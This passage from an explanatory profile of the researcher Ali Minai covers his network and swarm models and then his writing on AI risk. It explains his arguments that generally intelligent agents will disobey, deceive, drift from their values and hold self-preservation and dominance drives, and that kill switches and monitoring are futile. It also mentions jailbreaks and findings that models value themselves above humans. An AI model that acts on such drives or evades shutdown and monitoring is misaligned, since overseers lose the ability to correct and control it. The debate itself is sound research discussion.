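where m is the number of links in the network, L_c is the number inside module c, and d_c counts the link-ends at its members. Take two triangles joined by a single link. There are seven links, with three inside each triangle and seven link-ends at each triangle's corners, so Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Treating the whole network as one module gives 0. The calculation is the same whether the corners are neurons, words or people.

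Minai told NSF that a major issue was which real networks the team could use. Facebook content was extremely difficult to obtain for research. Twitter was more open, but the researchers could collect only a fraction of its posts, and many of those were noise. Kevin Crowston, an NSF programme director, said he would like to see how the plan to detect innovation in such text turned out.

### What followed the award

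The project ended in August 2017 according to the grant record. The University of Cincinnati's directory lists August 2015, probably the end date before an extension. In 2018 Minai, Simona Doboli, Kenworthy, Paulus and others published a method for detecting novelty in collections of short texts, a central problem in the project. Minai and M. Shekfeh published a model of learning and creativity in human networks the same year. In 2021 Minai and Simona Doboli were among the editors of *Creativity and Innovation*. According to the bookseller Mighty Ape, the book covers experiments with people, neural models of how concepts combine, and simulations of collective creativity.

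The clearest continuation of the project was *Toward the Development of a Computer-Assisted, Real-Time Assessment of Ideational Dynamics* (Kenworthy, Doboli and colleagues, 2023), supported by a different funder, the US Army Research Office. Minai and Paulus were among the co-authors, and the paper first appeared online in 2022. It describes a method for following a group's ideas through semantic space, in which texts with similar meanings are close together. The method estimates which region the group is using and how far each new idea extends it.

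For example, if a group discussing a university has proposed only new car parks, suggesting another adds almost nothing to the region its ideas cover. Suggesting free bus passes extends that region a little, and suggesting evening classes extends it further. Distance alone is a poor guide to creativity, because an irrelevant remark would also be far from all the earlier ideas. Kenworthy and colleagues therefore also estimated how relevant and how well developed each idea was, and compared the estimates with human ratings.

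They hoped to give groups live feedback so that more new ideas would survive into the final decision. Minai had told NSF that he wanted to catch creativity "in the act", and this work comes close. But it studies idea-generation sessions, while the original aim was to find creative ideas among very large numbers of people online.

### A swarm that builds without a plan

Around 2000, Minai also studied how chaotic systems, whose behaviour is very sensitive to small differences, can synchronize, and he applied this to digital communication. His curriculum vitae on the International Neural Network Society's website lists a 2006 paper on teams of unmanned aircraft that must balance searching for targets with responding to those they have found.

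In 2003, Minai, H. Leung and R. Kothari published a paper in *Physical Review E* on a phase transition in a swarm algorithm for self-organised construction. In such an algorithm, the builders have no plan of the finished structure. Each follows a simple rule about what is nearby, much as a termite is more likely to drop mud where others already have. A phase transition is a sudden change in the behaviour of a whole system as some condition changes gradually, such as water freezing as it cools.

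A simple model, different from theirs, shows how a building swarm can have one. Suppose each pellet leads builders to add R more pellets on average. If R is below 1, a single pellet leads to an average pile of 1/(1 − R):

| R | Average size of pile |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 pellets |
| 0.9 | 10 pellets |
| 0.99 | 100 pellets |
| Above 1 | No limit until the mud or space runs out |

Above 1, some piles still die out early, but others keep growing. A slight change in how strongly mud attracts each builder can therefore determine whether together they make scattered heaps or a large structure.

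Other researchers found a similar transition in a model of real insects. In *Attraction, Dynamics, and Phase Transitions in Fire Ant Tower-Building*, simulated ants respond only to their neighbours. The ants could build towers when they attracted one another, and the outcome depended on the balance between this attraction and random movement.

### How much do the principles explain?

Physics has a demanding standard for claims that different systems follow the same principles. Near certain phase transitions, some fluids and magnets change according to the same mathematical laws, with the same exponents, even though they are made of different parts. Physicists can measure the exponents in one system and use them to predict how another will behave. A comparable result for brains and societies would be strong evidence for Minai's view.

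His own models support a weaker version. Small-world structure is the best example of an idea that worked in more than one model. It reduced the wiring needed in his associative memory and, together with hubs, helped produce unique combinations in his model of thinking. The benefits differed, but in both cases a few shortcuts made a mostly local network more effective, so the first result would have been a good reason to try the same structure in the second model.

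Extending this to groups of people is riskier. Shortcuts between distant colleagues may spread a good idea quickly, but they may also lead everyone to adopt the same early idea and stop looking for others. The INSPIRE team proposed to study when connections increase innovation and when they suppress it. General principles of networks had not settled this question, so the team needed experiments with people.

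Each model also depended on assumptions about its subject. The hippocampal model needed groups of cells for different contexts and a particular loop between two brain regions. The model of thinking needed a critic, because a mind that only combined concepts would produce a lot of nonsense. A building swarm needs a rule for when to add material. None of these assumptions follows from self-organisation in general, and changing them can change the result.

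Models of groups must also specify what passes between people. Neurons exchange signals, but a person can share a whole idea, explain part of it or keep it private. In *From semantic memory to collective creativity* (2026), each simulated person has a semantic network and generates ideas by taking a random walk of fixed length through it. They all search in the same way, so any systematic difference in their ideas must come from the layout of their networks. When they interact, they exchange the concepts they visited and the links between them. The first part of this model addresses a question very close to the one Minai asked in 2012. The rule for exchange is a new assumption, and only research on people can show whether it is realistic.

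## How did he come to write for 3 Quarks Daily, and what does he argue about AI?

*3 Quarks Daily* (3QD) is an online magazine, launched in 2004, that publishes original essays and links to writing elsewhere. It recruits columnists through open calls and does not pay them. How Minai became a columnist is unclear. He does not appear on three of the magazine's published lists of new columnists, including one from June 2020.

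Two of his 3 Quarks Daily essays date from the period of GPT-4, a large language model (LLM) that OpenAI released in March 2023. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Minai later took up similar questions in academic papers, turning from the LLMs of the day to the machines that might follow them.

### Barely intelligent but dangerous

In *Thinking Through the Risks of AI* (April 2023), Minai called LLMs barely intelligent but dangerous. He stressed misinformation and the concentration of power, neither of which requires a machine with aims of its own. A propagandist can use a program that writes persuasive falsehoods for almost nothing, whether or not the program understands them. That spring, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but Minai did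 not.

In *The Ghost in the Machine*, he approached LLMs through emergence, an idea he had already applied to brains and swarms. Training rewards a model only for predicting text, yet trained models can also translate, summarise and write computer code. Someone who studies emergence would not assume that a simple training task produces only simple behaviour. By 2025 he was also applying the idea to values, warning that a system can acquire values nobody chose.

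In 2023 Minai expected AI to need some years to automate the work of scientists. About three and a half years later, on November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Both companies also supplied versions that the proof-checking program Lean can verify. VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the still unproved P ≠ NP conjecture, had been an open problem since the late 1970s. The proofs are consistent with Minai's forecast, since "some years" could mean three and a half and proving theorems is only part of what scientists do. His low opinion of the models' intelligence looks more dated, at least when applied to later models and in the ordinary sense of the word, though Minai uses "intelligence" in his own sense.

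### General intelligence as an animal has it

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf "productively, actively, creatively, and opportunistically" in almost every situation it meets there, including extremely novel ones. A common alternative defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do almost all economically useful tasks at least as well as people, which Minai finds too centred on humans. By his definition, a rat that finds food in an unfamiliar sewer shows general intelligence, but a program that only drafts contracts on request does not, however good the contracts are.

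An agent of this kind needs perception, cognition, behaviour and drives, which Minai treats as the core of its mental architecture. It also needs memory and a world model, an internal grasp of what is likely, plausible or impossible in its surroundings. What it can do depends on its affordances, the possibilities for perception and action that an environment offers a particular agent. For example, a thin branch offers a perch to a sparrow but not to a cow. Drives give the agent a reason to act. Minai treats self-preservation as the root drive and derives others from it, such as avoiding risk and seeking dominance.

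The LLMs of early 2025 fell well short of the requirements on this list. Minai described them as passive, with no drives, and said their knowledge of the physical world was second-hand "book learning". He called them at best an important first step towards AGI. He acknowledged that developers were already building agents on top of them, some with robot bodies, but noted that most of these agents were still limited to particular tasks or domains.

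Much of his argument depends on this definition. If a generally intelligent agent by definition acts on its own behalf, it cannot exist only to serve people, and anyone who wants AGI as a tool will object here. In a personal statement in Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, says the term AGI now covers two different things and predicts that people will stop using it. One is a system like the ship's computer in *Star Trek*, which can answer anything and operate software but has no goals of its own. The other is a human-like agent that directs itself. Kanan expects the ship's computer first, and his main worry about it is that too few people or organisations will control it, which is close to what Minai feared in 2023.

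In his 2025 paper, Minai responds to the idea of AGI as a tool. He argues that people would want an AGI servant so that they would not have to work out every step themselves, and that the more of this work it takes over, the more it must become an agent.

### The conflict between safety and performance

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour consistent with human norms and preferences. Minai argues that a generally intelligent agent cannot be completely aligned, even in principle. One of his examples is a robot attendant in a nursing home.

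The home's manager tells the robot to keep a resident safe. Locking her in her room would satisfy that instruction, and no instruction can exclude every harmful way of carrying it out. Minai cites the best-known illustration of this problem, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips pursues that goal to disastrous lengths. The home is also unpredictable. A visitor may faint, a lift may break down, or the resident may refuse her medicine, so the robot has to choose its own sub-goals and means as it goes along.

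To do that, it needs what Minai calls performance attributes, or P-attributes. He lists 13, including autonomy, self-motivation, creativity, imagination, the flexibility to change plans and lifelong learning. The manager also wants it to have safety attributes, or S-attributes, such as obedience, honesty, reliability and transparency. Minai believes the two sets conflict. A robot with imagination can also make up a story about its day. One that works without supervision can disobey, and one that never stops learning may lose the good behaviour its makers gave it, by gradual dilution or by choice. He calls these capacities for harm "features, not bugs" in any intelligent agent that must cope with a dangerous world.

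Minai has other reasons for pessimism. People disagree about values across cultures and ideologies, so the robot has no single set to match. For this reason, he thinks "alignment" is not quite the right word. The agent and its environment are also both complex systems. Behaviour emerges from their interaction, so nobody can list in advance every situation the agent will meet or predict what it will do in each. Its values emerge in the same way and may change with experience.

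Minai thinks AGI poses a different kind of danger from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which societies already live with. Scientists understand those weapons well, their uses are narrow enough to regulate, and a person has to decide to use them. AGI would have uses almost everywhere and could act by itself. Even an agent with modest P-attributes might improve its own abilities step by step.

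These arguments don't prove that a completely aligned agent is impossible. An agent could be capable of harm without being inclined to do it, just as most human carers could steal from their patients but never do. But because the world is so complex, nobody can show beforehand that an agent that keeps learning will behave well in situations no one has imagined, even though it might. This weaker conclusion still matters because people deciding whether to release such an agent would want a guarantee that it will behave well.

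Safety and performance also conflict less consistently than Minai suggests. Autonomy conflicts with obedience, but honesty and reliability usually make a carer more useful. Minai overstates his case when he says that even a robot waiter would need all 13 P-attributes to be useful, because one of them is the ability to do things that humans cannot, which human waiters are useful without.

### How often is "almost always"?

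Minai proposes bounded alignment in place of complete alignment. An agent meets this standard if its behaviour is "almost always acceptable – though not necessarily optimal" to almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it. He modelled the term on bounded rationality, the idea associated with Herbert Simon that decision-makers settle for good enough choices because their time and information are limited. He says people should expect no more of AGI than they expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

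Minai does not put a figure on "almost always", and the figure matters a great deal once there are many agents. Suppose there are a million, each acting 1,000 times a day:

| Acceptable acts | Unacceptable acts by one agent | Unacceptable acts by all agents, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 a day | 10 million |
| 99.99% | 1 every 10 days | 100,000 |
| 99.9999% | 1 every 1,000 days | 1,000 |
| 99.9999999% | 1 every 2,700 years or so | 1 |

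At 99.99 per cent, each agent behaves better than many people do, acting unacceptably only once in ten days, but a million agents still commit 100,000 unacceptable acts every day. A million is a conservative figure, because Minai expects millions or even billions of AGI agents. At the same rate, a billion would commit 100 million unacceptable acts a day.

The definition treats a hundred thousand rude replies a day the same as a hundred thousand wrong doses of medicine, though the first would be a nuisance and the second a catastrophe. A usable version would need different rates for different degrees of harm. Timing also matters. Human misconduct is mostly scattered because people differ. Minai points out that AGI agents could easily replicate their minds. Copies of one mind would share its faults, so a single unusual event might cause all of them to make the same bad decision at once.

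Another difficulty is that the words "almost everyone" permit persistent mistreatment of a minority. If an agent's behaviour is acceptable to 99 per cent of people, the other 1 per cent may be different people each time or the same small group every time. A rule that no group should bear much more than its share of the failures would deal with this and be compatible with the rest of his proposal.

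The figures show that a standard taken from individual people and pets is too lax for a very large population of machines, but they do not make complete alignment a realistic aim.

### Teaching values from the beginning

Developers usually train a base model on huge amounts of data, then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, to make it more likely to give acceptable responses. Minai compares this to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves, except that the model already has vast knowledge by then. He thinks the result is "a thin veneer of civility" and sees evidence for this in jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's safety training. He also cites research by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that LLMs developed coherent value systems as they grew larger and in some cases valued themselves above humans.

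He gives other safety methods only limited credit. Anthropic trains its models with a written constitution, but Minai objects that such a document can cover only what its writers thought of. Researchers can study a network's internal representations to see how it makes decisions, but he expects this to become infeasible in very large systems that keep learning. Monitoring depends on people foreseeing how an agent might fail, and he calls kill switches "counterproductive and futile".

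His doubts about monitoring and kill switches depend on his expectation that AGI will take the form of small, self-contained agents operating in the physical world and online without constant supervision. The most capable models of 2026 run in data centres, where their owners can record what they do and shut them down. Even if he is right about the future, monitoring is still worthwhile for current systems.

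Minai bases his own proposals on three principles. First, designers should build AGI agents so that agents and humans can form adequate theories of mind of each other, meaning that each can work out what the other believes and wants. This would make the agents easier to instruct and correct. Second, designers should give the agents innate characteristics that make alignment easier, perhaps including fixed features that expose misalignment before it becomes dangerous. Third, they should include ethical principles in an agent's training from the start.

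Minai calls his method for carrying out the last principle "developmental value learning". An agent's perception, thought and behaviour would grow more complex in stages, and at each stage it would learn values suited to its abilities. A child learns not to throw tantrums long before learning to handle money fairly, and owners house-train a puppy before its behaviour becomes too complex. An agent trained this way would never have great abilities without some values to govern them. Minai hopes the values would become so much a part of the agent's mind that it would find breaking them intolerable. He accepts that they might still fail under stress or bad influences, as they do in people.

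The paper includes no experiment to show that this would work, but researchers could test the central idea on a small scale. They could train two identical networks on the same material, teaching values to one at every stage and to the other only at the end. They could then give both the same harmful training and measure how soon each began to misbehave. If there were no difference, the case for teaching values early would be much weaker.

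Several leading neuroscientists and AI researchers share his interest in development. In their introduction, Fellous and colleagues note that children learn about the world and adapt to their culture over a long period, whereas LLMs are fine-tuned only after their main training. They consider this approach inefficient and inflexible. Minai extends their criticism, which is mainly about how well the models learn, to how well they behave.

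### Are animals a sound guide?

Minai cites animals as evidence that general intelligence never comes with perfect obedience, and he also uses them as a model for building safer machines.

Animals offer suggestive but limited evidence. They are worth looking at because they are the only generally intelligent agents anyone has been able to study. But evolution shaped all of them to survive and reproduce, which may be why they are wilful. Engineers might build a capable agent that cares much less about itself. Minai answers that an agent with no sense of self-preservation, curiosity or goals of its own could not succeed in a hazardous and changing world. That is plausible for a robot that has to look after itself for years, but less plausible for an agent whose owners repair it, supply its power and can restore it from a backup.

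Minai stresses that AGI will not resemble animals by default. Drawing on Thomas Nagel's 1974 essay about what it is like to be a bat, he observes that people cannot imagine a bat's experience but can still understand much of what animals do. A person understands why a bird flies away or a bee stings, because people also flee from danger and fight back. AGI agents would not be biological and might not age, have relatives or fear the same injuries. They could also modify their own minds rapidly. He expects them to be "far more inscrutable" than any animal, so he wants designers to make them more like animals.

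Making AI more like humans has its own risks. Humans understand one another better than they understand any other species, yet they still lie, cheat and go to war. An agent with human-like drives might also acquire human vices, and one that understood people well would be better at deceiving them. Minai's own hierarchy of drives includes dominance-seeking. By 2026 he was calling for research into how traits such as aggression and competitiveness relate to the quality of intelligence. This is the right question, because designers can leave aggression out if it is separable from intelligence, but otherwise making AGI more natural will also make it more dangerous.

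### Dogs, not wolves

He raised that question in "Natural AI", his contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, which appeared in January 2026. Fellous and colleagues wrote the report after an August 2025 workshop on how neuroscience and AI could help each other, and included personal statements from the participants.

Minai begins his statement by arguing that a complex system needs a very specific arrangement of different parts to succeed, and that few of the possible arrangements work. Engineers find them by design, and organisms get them from evolution and development. Most AI systems start with a regular, generic structure, and training produces the specialised arrangement. He grants that this is effective but says it takes a great deal of data and computation. It also leaves the final arrangement largely to chance features of the data and the learning process, so misalignments may emerge that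 are hard to detect.

His remedy is to keep machine learning but give deliberate design a larger role. He blames the failure of early, rule-based AI on the belief that engineering was enough, and thinks today's reliance on learning and search is better but still too narrow. He argues that designers should draw on psychology and on developmental and evolutionary biology as well as neuroscience, and think of AGI agents as artificial living species. He made a related case for learning from nature in his earlier paper *Deep Intelligence* (2023).

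The statement also goes further than the 2025 paper on communication. He writes that mutual understanding requires both a shared language and corresponding "languages of thought". He therefore argues that AI agents should think like people as far as possible, as well as talk like them.

Some other contributors to *NeuroAI and Beyond* have compatible aims. Jean-Marc Fellous argues that artificial emotions could help AI systems weigh the consequences of their actions and align with people. The section on robotics, however, includes the question of how engineers can design robots that are "guaranteed to be (certifiably) safe". In Minai's view, no one can guarantee that for a robot with general intelligence, though it may be possible for a machine with a narrow job and a limited range of movements.

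Minai wants AI agents to be ethical by disposition and choice instead of by compulsion. He suggests that designers could study animal drives and emotions to give agents stable, cooperative natures, and so "build dogs, not wolves". But people domesticated dogs over thousands of years and were more intelligent than the animals throughout, while designers of AGI might be more intelligent than their agents only at the beginning. Minai had acknowledged this problem in 2025, when he wrote that if AGI agents became significantly more intelligent than humans, people might be no more able to constrain the agents' attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours.
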